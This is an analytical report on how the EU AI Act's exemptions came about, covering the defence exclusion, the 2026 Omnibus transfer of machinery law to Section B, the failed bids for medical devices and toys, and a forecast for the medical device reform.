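Governments sought the defence exemption for themselves. The Commission's 2021 proposal already excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Governments wanted a broader exclusion, and the Slovenian presidency drafted a compromise in the second half of that year. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL 2022) complained that the justification for this text left basic questions open, such as whether the exclusion covered a company that developed a system on its own initiative to sell to armies, or military activities without lethal force, such as peacekeeping.

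*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what followed, using more than 100 documents the journalists obtained from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The text that ambassadors agreed that day and ministers adopted in December exempted military, defence and national security uses. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributes the exemption to the wishes of several member states. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden later backed France.

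These countries and France together have a little over 40% of the EU's population, enough to block any text without the exemption. They might not have blocked the whole Act over it, but Parliament could not be sure. A source on Parliament's side told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle was one of the toughest and that Parliament lost it.

The governments had wanted this for some time. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the national security exception in EU law covers only purely governmental activity. EU law still applies if a state makes private companies take part, for instance by ordering telecoms firms to keep customer data. According to Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), member states responded in 2021 by trying to write a broader exception, covering private actors too, into a planned regulation on electronic privacy. That regulation stalled,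 and the wording went into the AI Act almost unchanged. Governments obtained a similar exception in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty outside the EU. A demand made in three separate negotiations is unlikely to have come from a single company's campaign.

The defence exemption is strong evidence that governments get what they want when enough of them want it, but defence also has a legal advantage. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* shows that the Act justifies the exclusion partly by Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. No treaty article gives member states sole responsibility for lifts or medical devices. A manufacturer also has to persuade a government to take up its cause before that government's votes can help. Money and information may both matter at that stage, which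 takes place in national capitals that EU lobbying data do not cover.

Private defence suppliers also benefit, but their gain may be small because only exclusive use is exempt. Vogiatzoglou points out that a company that also sells to the police would have to build two versions of its system or one that complies. Much military AI starts as a commercial product, and a version that only armies and intelligence services may buy might not be profitable.

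## The view that exemptions go to sectors already regulated

Manufacturers who ask for exemptions say that sector law already makes their products safe, and that a second set of rules costs money without protecting anyone. They seldom cite the size of their coalition or the votes their government holds. If they are right, an industry's chance of an exemption depends mainly on the law that already governs its products, and lobbying only draws officials' attention to the overlap.

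### The argument that a second assessment adds nothing

The fullest version of this argument is in *Q&A* (April 2026), in which the trade association DIGITALEUROPE defends moving every product law in Section A to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE says it wants one compliance procedure instead of two, with the AI requirements written into each product's own law, and denies wanting weaker duties. The maker of an industrial robot already has to assess how the robot could injure someone, so workers gain nothing if the AI Act makes the company assess the same injuries again under different headings.

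The case is more persuasive where the two laws conflict. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the AI Act requires risks to be reduced as far as technically feasible, while medical device law allows a risk if the benefit to patients justifies it. For example, a scanner's software might miss fewer tumours only if it is tuned in a way that raises more false alarms. Under device law, the manufacturer weighs the harm of unnecessary biopsies against the lives saved. DIGITALEUROPE fears that the AI Act would not allow that trade-off. The laws also use different tests for when an update is big enough to need a new assessment, so the same update could need one under one law but not the other.

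Another complaint is that too few bodies can do the testing. Only about 20 of the 44 bodies that inspect medical devices planned to seek approval under the AI Act. Where sector law lets manufacturers certify their own products by following official standards, the AI Act allows this only if official AI standards also exist. Otherwise, manufacturers have to pay an outside body.

The *Q&A* overstates the problem when it describes two procedures that "cannot be merged into one". Article 43(3) of the Act already makes the AI requirements part of the sector's own assessment. DIGITALEUROPE concedes later in the same paper that this saves administrative steps, but still objects that nothing removes duplicate requirements.

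The Omnibus dealt with several of these complaints without moving any sector. The European Union's final text lets testing bodies apply for both approvals at once and requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with both laws together. Bodies approved under sector law may also assess AI, under certain conditions, from July 2026 to January 2028. The duties for Section A products start six months after that period ends, so it mostly helps manufacturers who apply early.

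In the Omnibus, legislators took both sides on whether the AI Act duplicates the product laws. In one recital, they describe the Act as complementing those laws "without duplicating them". Five recitals later, they justify the machinery transfer partly by saying that the Act and the machinery regulation "might lead to overlaps".

### Where the €600,000 figure comes from

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement on the deal that negotiators reached in May, claims that the machinery transfer saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year.

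The association has given two sources for the number. In the April *Q&A*, it attributed a cost of nearly €600,000, for a company with 50 employees, to "Commission methodology". In the May statement, it cited a study by the German AI Association. The association's director general also cited that study in a March article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), where a footnote lists €300,000 a year for operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff, which add up to €600,000. The Commission's cost study supports only the lower end of the article's range, €320,000.

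The German study, by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, did not add these amounts together. The researchers interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, and the sums are what different interviewees expected to pay:

| Expected cost | Who expected it |
|---|---|
| About €100,000 a year for compliance staff | AI providers, with start-ups of fewer than 20 people as the worrying case |
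| More than €200,000 for certification | One medical technology company |
| €200,000 to €300,000 a year in total compliance costs | Legal technology companies |

The €600,000 figure therefore does not represent any company in the study. It uses the top of the range for legal software, which is not a Section A product, and the legal companies' annual totals may already include staff and certification costs.

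Calling this spending "duplicative" assumes that sector law already requires all the work the money pays for, which the study did not test. Kilian and colleagues found that companies in regulated sectors such as healthcare seemed better placed to adapt because of their experience with regulation, although even they had trouble fitting the AI Act to device law.

The Commission's figures have a similar limit. The think tank CEPS, which helped write the Commission's cost study, explains in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that a new quality management system could cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain, but that a company pays the full amount only if it has no such system. Commission staff made the same point in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), calling it "misleading" to count this cost because most companies making AI already had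 such a system.

The cost figure therefore conflicts with the duplication argument. A machine maker whose sector law already requires everything in the AI Act has done most of the work and faces a small extra cost. If it faces €600,000 of new work, much of that work must go beyond what sector law required. Proving the same fact twice in two formats does cost manufacturers something, perhaps a lot for a small company. But none of these studies measured that cost separately, and it is the only cost that an exemption could remove without removing protection.

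### Why transport started in Section B

Transport is industry's best precedent for exempting sectors that are already regulated. When the Commission drafted the AI Act, it listed the laws on cars, aircraft, ships' equipment and trains separately, so these products never came under the high-risk duties directly. DIGITALEUROPE says this is because they already undergo a rigorous approval process and should not need a parallel one. It asks why the same reasoning should not cover medical devices and machinery.

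The form of the laws is a better explanation than their strictness. Section A contains laws built on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's usual model for product safety, in which, as Kilian and colleagues describe it, the law sets only essential requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. The AI Act follows the same model, so its requirements fit into a lift or toy manufacturer's existing procedure. In transport, by contrast, designated bodies approve a type of car or certify an aircraft against technical requirements that the Commission updates through its own legal acts. Applying the AI Act directly would have added a second system alongside the existing approval system.

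The Act's recital on transport, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, supports this reading because it directs the Commission not to interfere with each sector's existing conformity assessment. A 2022 draft opinion for the European Parliament's transport committee reflects a similar concern about parallel systems, putting legal fragmentation and uncertainty first among the barriers to AI in the sector. But medical devices are also among the most heavily regulated products in the EU, and the Commission originally put them in Section A.

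Marine equipment might be an exception, but the precedent is weak. DIGITALEUROPE cites the marine equipment directive as proof that Section B already contains a New Legislative Framework law, though the same answer lists marine equipment among the regimes outside the framework.

DIGITALEUROPE adds that nobody complains that AI in cars or aircraft is regulated inconsistently with the rest of the Act. But the matching sector requirements still have no date, so there is little yet that could be inconsistent. The European Union also had to use the Omnibus to add references to the AI requirements to seven more articles of the aviation safety law, because the 2024 Act had missed some of the places where the Commission writes aviation rules. Aircraft still need certification, but moving a sector to Section B does not create AI rules for it.

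### What the product laws require of AI

If sector law already covers AI, the sector laws should contain rules about it. In *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* ("Analysis of AI requirements in EU legislation and effects of a sector exit"), TÜV AI.Lab (2026) searched the twelve laws then in Section A for provisions on AI or on autonomous or self-evolving systems, and assessed how far these addressed risks specific to AI.

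It found no AI-specific requirements in eleven of the twelve laws. Medical device law has general rules on software design, risk management and performance, but none written for systems that learn from data. The new toy regulation, which replaces the current directive in 2030, mentions AI only in its recitals, which refer toy makers to the AI Act. Moving toys to Section B would therefore have removed the rules the toy law relied on. Only the machinery regulation has its own AI provisions, which cover self-evolving machines and autonomous mobile machines.

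DIGITALEUROPE replies that the count describes the laws before a transfer, and that the purpose of a transfer is to add AI requirements to them. That is a fair description of the plan, but it changes the argument from saying that these laws already contain AI rules to saying that they will. The AI Act would be redundant today only if they already did.

Counting certificates overstates how much protection sector law gives, but counting mentions of AI understates it, because a law can cover a danger without naming the technology behind it. If lift law forbids doors that crush passengers, it applies whether a spring or a neural network closes the doors.

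TÜV AI.Lab also has a financial interest in the answer, because five of Germany's TÜV testing companies own it and testing bodies earn money from assessments. BSI, a British competitor, charges clients with up to ten sites a non-refundable application fee of €6,535 before any AI testing begins. DIGITALEUROPE accuses the certification industry of defending a guaranteed stream of mandatory tests. The accusation is plausible, but it does not affect the finding about the eleven laws, which anyone can check in the texts. TÜV AI.Lab's interest could more easily bias its forecasts. It predicted a gap of five to ten years, assuming that legislators would have to amend each sector law and that new standards would follow. DIGITALEUROPE answered that the Commission could use delegated acts, which are much faster, and that the high-risk duties were facing a delay anyway. For machinery, there will be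 no gap beyond the general postponement if the Commission meets its August 2028 deadline.

### An AI safety stop on a press

A single product shows the overlap more clearly than a count. Many metal presses have a light barrier, a row of beams across the opening that stops the press when anything breaks one. Suppose a manufacturer replaces the barrier with a camera and a model trained to recognise people, so that a falling scrap of metal no longer halts production. The model does not change after training. Assume the press is a type that needs an outside check, because otherwise the AI Act would not have classed the camera as high-risk.

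The table compares the main AI Act duties with the text of the machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, before the Commission adds anything to it.

| AI Act duty | What machinery law already requires | What it leaves out for this camera |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A risk assessment that sets the limits of the safety function | Little |
| Quality of training data | No specific rule | The whole duty |
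| Logging | A five-year log of interventions and safety software versions | Records of the camera's decisions, which only self-evolving systems must keep |
| Instructions that state accuracy and limits | Instructions on safe use and precautions | An explicit duty to state how often the model misses a person |
| Human oversight | An emergency stop that works at all times, as a backup to other safeguards | Little |
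| Accuracy and robustness | Errors in the control logic must not create hazards | An explicit duty to measure accuracy, for example in poor light |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against corrupted software and foreseeable attacks | Little, though nothing on attacks specific to AI |
| Quality management, monitoring after sale, incident reports | Not enough for legislators, who told the Commission to add matching rules | Depends on the Commission's drafting |

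Industry is right that existing rules already cover the AI Act's requirements in roughly half the rows in the table. The requirements for an emergency stop and for protection against tampering do the same job as their AI Act counterparts, so documenting them a second time would not make anyone safer.

Machinery law arguably covers every row, because it forbids logic errors that create hazards, such as a camera overlooking a kneeling worker. But it does not settle how to find such an error before an accident. An inspector can test a light barrier by putting a rod through each beam, but cannot show a camera every posture, uniform and shadow, so confidence in the camera depends on which images the developer used and how the developer measured the misses. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists this dependence on data, along with behaviour that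 varies by chance, among the reasons AI is hard to standardise. The largest gaps are in the rows about data and measurement.

If the model kept learning in the factory, machinery law would also require the manufacturer to keep the machine within its defined task, record safety decisions and retain them for a year, and make sure that someone could correct the machine at any time. Self-evolving safety components that use machine learning must undergo outside assessment, according to the European Parliament's summary of the regulation. TÜV AI.Lab interprets these rules as excluding models that are fixed after training, which it considers the most relevant kind in practice.

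Bonefeld-Dahl describes a real manufacturer in nearly this position. Animals kept triggering its light barriers at night and stopping production, so the company developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects. It then listed the AI Act requirements, including technical documentation, bias evidence, penetration testing and monitoring after sale, and dropped the project. The case shows that the duties can stop a useful product, and the old barriers may have been no safer than the camera. But bias evidence is relevant here because the camera, unlike a light barrier, has to recognize people, and it could be worse at recognizing someone in a wheelchair. The list also includes data protection impact assessments, which come from data protection law and would still apply after a transfer to Section B.

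### What the account predicts

Two versions of this account predict different winners. If strict sector law earns an exemption, medical devices should have left Section A before machinery. If sector law earns an exemption by already dealing with AI, machinery should have left first and toys should have stayed, as happened in 2026. The second version fits better, but the press shows how thinly machinery law covered AI. Legislators did not treat machinery law as equivalent either, since they ordered the Commission to add the missing requirements. Their recital refers to "the specific nature of machinery" without explaining how machinery differs from lifts or pressure equipment.

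Both versions predict that industries without a safety law of their own will fail to win exemptions. No sector regulator approves chatbots or programs that sort job applications, so developers of general-purpose models cannot claim that an exemption would remove duplicate rules. If they win relief anyway, something else must explain it. The lighter duties for banks fit the account well, because compliance with the specific governance rules that banks already follow counts toward those duties. The defence exemption does not fit, because it is based on national responsibility for security and does not depend on equivalent rules being in place.

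A fairer test of this account will come by August 2027, with the delegated acts on the eleven laws still in Section A. These acts can grant relief only where the existing law gives equivalent protection, which is the industry's own argument for exemptions. If the account is right, medical device makers should get relief on risk management and quality systems, which their law covers in detail, but not on training data. If makers of a politically important product get relief on training data as well, lobbying or government support would be the more likely reason.

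An exemption also needs replacement rules with a deadline, or it is simply deregulation. The proposal to move medical devices gave the Commission power to set AI requirements but did not prescribe elements such as data governance policies or robustness tests, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU MDR and IVDR poised to remain main framework for medical AI* (2026). Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* objects that nothing guaranteed when such rules would arrive, and that device law focuses on manufacturers without imposing comparable duties on the hospitals that use the software. The objection about users also applies to factories that run AI-driven machines.

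The Commission has a deadline for the machinery rules and a list of what they must contain, and manufacturers can use the AI Act's own standards until machinery standards exist. Bisconti and Galisai favour a similar division for standards, with common rules for all AI and sector profiles that adapt them. In the press example, the common rules would set the method for measuring missed detections, and the machinery profile would set the acceptable limit. But the Omnibus provides no fallback if the Commission misses the deadline. In that case, the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply to the press in August 2028, and the machinery rules meant to replace them would not exist.

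## Why machinery was exempted in 2026 and medical devices were not

During the AI Omnibus negotiations, industry asked legislators to move all twelve product laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B, but they moved only the one on machinery. Because every sector faced the same negotiators, deadline and political enthusiasm for cutting red tape, comparing the sectors is a good way to test the rival explanations.

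The test has weaknesses. Most of the bargaining took place in private, and most people who have described it had a stake in the outcome. The sectors also affected one another, because a government that had conceded on machinery had a reason to refuse the next request.

### What Parliament wanted and the Council refused

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 gave manufacturers more time but left every product law in its existing section. On 16 December, however, the Commission published a separate reform of the two medical device laws that would move both to Section B. *Simplification or Back to Square One?*, a commentary from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, explains that the digital department wanted to keep medical AI under the high-risk duties and make compliance easier, while the health department wanted to lift those duties unless the Commission later reinstated some of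 them. Medical devices therefore began with a published Commission text in favour of the transfer, which machinery lacked.

Parliament split between right and left on the issue. Members tabled their amendments on 12 February, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments*, reported that centrists and conservatives wanted to exclude all industrial uses of AI. Progressive groups wanted stronger enforcement and opposed most of the Commission's proposals. The right prevailed on 26 March, when Parliament adopted a negotiating position that moved the whole of Section A. The vote was 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The result surprised people in the medical sector; Medical Device Network reported that many observers had resigned themselves to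 thinking such a change "unlikely to happen".

The margin overstates support for the transfer because the package also contained the delay and the ban on fake-nude tools. Progressive members could vote for the package expecting governments to remove the transfer, which is how Caroli describes the left's strategy.

At first the strategy worked. The Council's Cypriot presidency consulted national officials on 1 April and then collected written comments. In a note of 17 April, it wrote that there was "no support in the Council" for such a radical change to the Act's architecture (Council of the EU (2026)). It named medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery as examples of the sectors affected, without suggesting that any had a better case than the others.

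Governments had practical reasons to refuse Parliament's plan. As Caroli describes it, the Commission would have written AI requirements into each sector's law at an unspecified date. Until then, manufacturers would not have known which AI rules would apply to them. The standards bodies, already late with the AI Act's own standards, would have had to produce sector versions as well.

### How Germany changed the negotiation

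In April, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told a meeting of chief executives that he would try "to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket", as quoted in Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Merz then lobbied other governments and the Commission directly as the talks entered their critical phase. According to Caroli, he bypassed his coalition partner, the Social Democrats. The exemption's sponsor was therefore the chancellor and his party rather than a united German government.

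The late-April trilogue ended without a deal, mainly because of industrial AI. Caroli writes that the European People's Party, the centre-right group to which Merz's Christian Democrats belong, was allegedly following Berlin's lead. The Commission, which had firmly opposed the transfer, began to soften its position. The following week, France and Italy joined Germany's side, and the Council slightly loosened its negotiating mandate. Negotiators reached agreement at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May. The deal transferred machinery and left the other eleven laws where they were.

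Germany, France and Italy together represented about 47% of the EU's population and needed only one more state to block a text. They could not impose an exemption, but they could weaken the Council's refusal. Parliament's negotiators had faced a united Council until late April, when they learned that Germany, its largest member, wanted much of what they wanted.

The deadline, by contrast, weakened the bargaining position of Parliament's right. Failure to reach a deal would have hurt the companies it was trying to help, whereas opponents of the transfer could have accepted the original Act. The side that loses more from failure usually has to settle for less, which may be why a majority of 569 votes secured the transfer of only one law out of twelve. On the preference-attainment scale, industry moved one step from the Commission's proposal towards its goal and fell eleven steps short. If machinery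 was the law that manufacturers cared about most, that count understates what they won.

Industry groups disagree about who deserves the credit. DIGITALEUROPE thanked Parliament and said the result showed what happens when legislators listen to industry. It pointed to a joint letter it had led, signed by over 50 EU and national associations. MedTech Europe, the device makers' association, attributed the machinery exemption to "sustained pressure from Germany" in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). Both associations have an interest in their own explanation, because DIGITALEUROPE can credit its campaign for the win and MedTech Europe can blame its loss on a force it could not match. But MedTech Europe's version agrees with Caroli's on the chancellor's role and better fits the timing, since Parliament had already taken industry's side in March without changing the Council's position.

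### Machinery, medical devices and toys compared

The table compares machinery with medical devices and toys, the two other candidates that came closest to a transfer. Budgets in the EU lobby register cover everything an organisation does in Brussels, so they do not show how much it spent on one annex. The table gives a count where a joint letter or official figure provides one, and entries marked "ranked" are judgements.

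| What is compared | Machinery | Medical devices | Toys | Does it predict the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's side | Joint letter from over 50 associations, led by DIGITALEUROPE | DIGITALEUROPE, MedTech Europe and COCIR; a sector of 38,000 companies | Ranked smallest | Toys yes, devices no |
| Opponents | industriAll Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation, BEUC | Health Action International, TÜV-Verband, BEUC | BEUC | No; machinery had the strongest organised opposition (ranked) |
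| Information supplied (ranked) | Second | First | Third | No; devices should have won |
| Public attention (ranked) | Low among voters, high among governments after April | Low | Low | No; all three should have won |
| Sponsoring government | Germany, later France and Italy | None that matched Merz's campaign | None that matched Merz's campaign | Yes |
| AI content of sector law | Rules for self-evolving and autonomous mobile machines | General software rules | AI only in recitals, which refer to the AI Act | Yes, but it cannot explain the timing |
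| Result | Section B, with replacement rules due by 2 August 2028 | Section A, with possible lighter duties | Section A, with possible lighter duties | |

Coalition size explains the outcome for toys but not for medical devices, which had a sizable coalition behind them. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the whole of Section A moved, and it lobbied for devices together with MedTech Europe and COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging and health IT equipment. They took their case to Commission President von der Leyen and to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels. According to the European Commission, the medical technology industry has more than 38,000 companies, about 90% of them small or medium-sized, employs more than 930,000 people and has a market of roughly €170 billion.

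Klüver's theory probably doesn't explain the machinery exemption, even if economic weight matters more than the number of lobbyists. Machinery employs more people than medical devices, but the theory depends on the weight of both sides, and trade unions opposed the machinery exemption. Unions can claim to speak for the people who would get hurt. With both sides counted, machinery's share of the total weight was probably no larger than that of devices.

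The information account explains the outcome less well, because device makers had specific clinical examples to offer. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (Olbrechts, 2026), a MedTech Europe article published in April as the trilogues were starting, described a company developing software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Device law already requires the company to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety over the product's life, and Olbrechts argued that a separate assessment of the AI would add no meaningful check for patients. Manufacturers of glucose monitors that use AI face the same situation. The cost figures and the warning about a shortage of testing bodies also applied to devices.

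However, officials had better information of their own on the main point. The coordination group for medical devices and the EU's AI Board had issued joint guidance on how the two sets of rules fit together. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, the guidance acknowledges that device law addresses the risks of software but does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, and describes the AI Act as filling that gap. Governments that read it had an official answer to the argument that the two sets of rules duplicate each other. Information may therefore have strengthened the refusal to exempt medical devices, which would fit exchange theory better than the ranking in the table suggests.

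Quiet politics cannot explain why the sectors were treated differently, because hardly any voter knew about any of the three requests. At most, it can explain why a transfer was possible. An extended version might say that officials saw medical devices and toys as riskier to exempt because an accident involving a patient or a child would get more press coverage than one on a factory floor. This would predict the result correctly, but the available accounts of the negotiation contain no direct evidence for it. It would also predict that lifts, which everybody uses, were riskier to exempt than pressure equipment, yet both stayed in Section A.

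Government sponsorship is the only explanation that accounts for both the result and its timing. Between 17 April and 7 May the camps, the arguments and the product laws barely changed, while Germany's campaign intensified and gained two large allies. But sponsorship by itself doesn't explain why only machinery was exempted. Merz spoke of industrial AI in general, which could include lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, yet none of these were exempted. Germany also has a large medical device industry, with companies such as Siemens Healthineers, so national interest alone would not have led the chancellor to stop at machinery.

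The machinery regulation had contained the same AI provisions since 2023, so they cannot explain why the Council refused in April but gave way in May. But when governments needed one law to concede, machinery was the easiest to defend because, as TÜV AI.Lab's analysis had found, it was the only one of the twelve laws with its own AI provisions. Toys were the hardest, because their new law relies on the AI Act. Most likely, German pressure led to the concession and the content of the product laws helped decide which sector received it.

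### How much the machinery exemption conceded

Governments may also have chosen machinery because moving it took relatively few products out of the Act. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs an outside check before sale, and the machinery regulation requires few such checks. industriAll Europe, the federation of unions in mining, manufacturing and energy, says that legislators cut the number of machinery categories needing an outside check from 25 to six during the 2023 negotiations on that regulation. It also says that industry lobbying led them to delete the term "high-risk machinery". If that is right, much of machine makers' relief comes from those earlier and far more obscure negotiations.

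The Petrie-Flom Center notes that the Act generally treats AI in medical devices and diagnostics as high-risk by default. Exempting medical devices would have removed the Act's direct duties from most medical AI, including systems that read scans or flag deteriorating patients. The machinery and medical device industries made the same request, but granting it for medical devices would have changed the Act much more.

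An example from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) shows how uncertain the reach of the machinery rules was. In Social Europe, the ETUC describes a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. No record exists that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The ETUC uses this to explain what workers lose when machinery leaves Section A. But if TÜV AI.Lab is right that the machinery regulation's AI provisions leave out models that are fixed after training, such a forklift may not have needed an outside check. In that case, it would never have been high-risk under the AI Act, and the workers would not have lost the protection the ETUC describes.

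The same uncertainty weakens industry's argument. DIGITALEUROPE's estimate that a typical small manufacturer would save up to €600,000 assumes that the manufacturer had a high-risk system to begin with. Nobody has published a count of the machines the exemption affects, so its size can only be inferred from the number of categories, and a single category can contain many products.

### What unions, consumer groups and device makers say

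IndustriAll Europe says the deal shows that workers' safety becomes negotiable when industrial lobbying intensifies. It blames the Commission, some member states and several groups in Parliament for treating regulation as a burden. The ETUC also attributes the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Bracy that the Omnibus removes critical AI systems from the rules and allows delegated acts that could undermine existing safeguards.

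The unions' account explains why the request got so far. Caroli, who has no members to satisfy, also calls industry's push "relentless". But device makers lobbied intensively too, with access to the Commission president and every government's ambassador, and they lost. If lobbying intensity had decided the matter, both sectors would have left Section A, or neither. The unions' account can explain the difference only if it includes Merz, and then it is nearly the same as MedTech Europe's.

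Whether workers are worse off is a separate question. The ETUC writes that the machinery regulation contains no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the Act's. This is true of training data and quality management, but the regulation does have rules for machines that keep learning. The ETUC's concern about a two-year gap is weaker, because product makers had no high-risk duties before August 2028. Its best point is that the Commission may not have written the machinery requirements by then. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement and cannot replace a missing one. The ETUC wants a timetable with milestones and a role for unions in the drafting, which would show before the deadline whether the Commission was likely to miss it.

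BEUC has a stronger case on the delegated acts than on the exemption. The exemption covers only one sector, while the acts may reduce duties for all the others through a procedure in which few outsiders take part.

Industry was also dissatisfied. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, told Bracy that the delay was the "bare minimum". Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative member of Parliament Axel Voss, welcomed the machinery change but said that such minor steps would not solve the structural problems. Complaints from every camp are weak evidence that the deal was balanced, since associations have to show their members that there is more to fight for. Caroli, however, more or less concludes from the complaints that it was balanced.

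MedTech Europe attributes its defeat to Germany's push for industrial AI and the Council's insistence on applying the AI Act and device law side by side. Both explanations are accurate, but they leave out a weakness in the device makers' request. Olbrechts was wrong to write that devices moved to Section B would "remain fully subject to the relevant requirements in the AI Act". Under Article 2(2), the Act's requirements would reach them only through rules that the Commission had yet to write into device law, and Parliament's position set no date for those rules. Olbrechts conceded that this created a real risk of a period in which neither regime clearly applied, and asked the Commission to act quickly.

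The machinery exemption also lacked a deadline for replacement rules until the last round of talks, when negotiators added one, along with a list of what those rules must contain. They could have done the same for medical devices, so the missing deadline does not explain why devices were not exempted. It shows only that governments would not accept an exemption without one.

A better explanation is that device makers had another route to an exemption. The separate reform of the device laws already proposed their transfer, so a government could refuse them in May without refusing them permanently. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) described the reform as the principal forum for resolving the overlap, and MedTech Europe called it "the critical vehicle" on the day of the deal. DIGITALEUROPE complained that negotiators had left devices out even though the Commission's December proposal would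 have fixed the problem, but that proposal may have made it easier to leave them out. Toy makers were also refused despite having no such alternative, which suggests that an industry could lose without one.

### The medical device reform

The reform is another test of the explanations because it involves the same request but different people. Its main purpose has little to do with AI. According to Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for Parliament's research service, an evaluation of the device rules had found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays before patients could get devices. The proposal is meant to reduce these problems while keeping patient safety the highest priority.

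The transfer to Section B is one of many provisions in the device proposal. The recital that justifies it, which the European doctors' organisation CPME (2026) reproduces in its proposed amendments, gives the aims as preventing overlaps and simplifying the framework. Under the same recital, the Commission may use its powers "where needed" to set specific requirements for AI, taking the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The Omnibus requires the Commission to write such rules for machinery by a fixed date, whereas the device proposal lets the Commission decide whether to write any.

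That matters to companies as well as patients. The Petrie-Flom Center warns that later acts could bring requirements back abruptly and force costly redesigns. A manufacturer that had already invested in testing its software for bias might have to compete with products built to the legal minimum. Doctors would rely on ordinary instructions for use, which usually describe a device's purpose and performance but include little about how its accuracy may drift as clinical practice changes.

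The rival explanations make different predictions about this reform:

- The government account predicts that the transfer will fail or shrink unless a large state adopts it as a cause.
- The sector-law account predicts a transfer only together with new AI rules, since device law still has none.
- Quiet politics predicts that it will pass, because the AI provision sits inside a long bill about certificates and supply.
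- The camp-size and information accounts also predict that it will pass, since device makers have a large industry and detailed evidence behind them.

So far, the reform has gone more smoothly than the Omnibus did. National officials began examining it article by article on 23 March 2026. By June, governments broadly welcomed its aims, but the Council of the EU recorded that it needed more work before they could agree on a common position. When ministers discussed it that month, Germany raised access to innovative products and the supply of devices, and France asked for early warnings of shortages, according to Paquiry of the news service Agence Europe. Ireland, which was about to take over the presidency, promised to move quickly.

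Opponents noticed the AI provision and tried to draw attention to it. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned in September that the device reform could bring an exit from the AI Act with little notice (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Its members earn money from testing, so it is not neutral, but it had identified the mechanism in Culpepper's theory.

Both legislators settled their positions in early December. Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. TÜV-Verband responded that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the transfer survived the vote. The full Parliament backed the same transfer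 in March and is unlikely to reject it now.

Health ministers adopted the Council's position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband welcomed some of the progress but criticised the ministers for accepting lower safety requirements for AI (TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*). This criticism is consistent with either a transfer to Section B or a narrower cut in the duties. In either case, the Council's position has changed since April, when the presidency found no support for taking whole sectors out.

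The setting probably contributed to the change. Health ministers are responsible for hospitals and the supply of devices, while the spring negotiators had to defend the AI Act's structure. In Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026), a report on the ministers' meeting, the Cypriot health minister, Neophytos Charalambides, praises simplification for keeping safe and innovative devices available. The report also covers heart screening, women's health and biotechnology, but does not mention AI. The Cypriot presidency had recorded the Council's refusal in April.

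### How likely the device exemption is

The forecast below estimates whether a law moving both device regulations to Section B will be in force by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties start for medical devices. It treats this as two steps.

The reform has about an 85% chance of becoming law by then. Parliament's full chamber still has to endorse the committee's text, and a trilogue will follow in 2027. Legislators have about 20 months from December 2026 to finish, and no government opposes the reform as a whole. The Omnibus took eight months, though it was shorter and had a stricter deadline. The main risk is a dispute over something other than AI, such as how often testing bodies must reassess a device.

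If the reform becomes law, the chance that it contains the transfer is about 70%. The Commission proposed the transfer, and Parliament's committee appears to have kept it. The Council's support is the least certain, but its ministers have already accepted less demanding AI rules in some form. The machinery transfer also gives negotiators a model that governments have approved once. But the spring refusal was broad, medical AI is a much larger part of the high-risk category than machinery, and the governments' AI experts may press their health colleagues to keep the Act intact. Given an 85% chance that the reform becomes law, the overall chance of the transfer is about 60%.

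A transfer of medical devices with compulsory replacement rules, like the one for machinery, has about a 40% chance, compared with about 20% for one that leaves the Commission free to do nothing. Governments insisted on a deadline and a list of requirements for machinery even though Germany, France and Italy had all backed that sector, and they have less reason to be lenient with devices that can miss a tumour.

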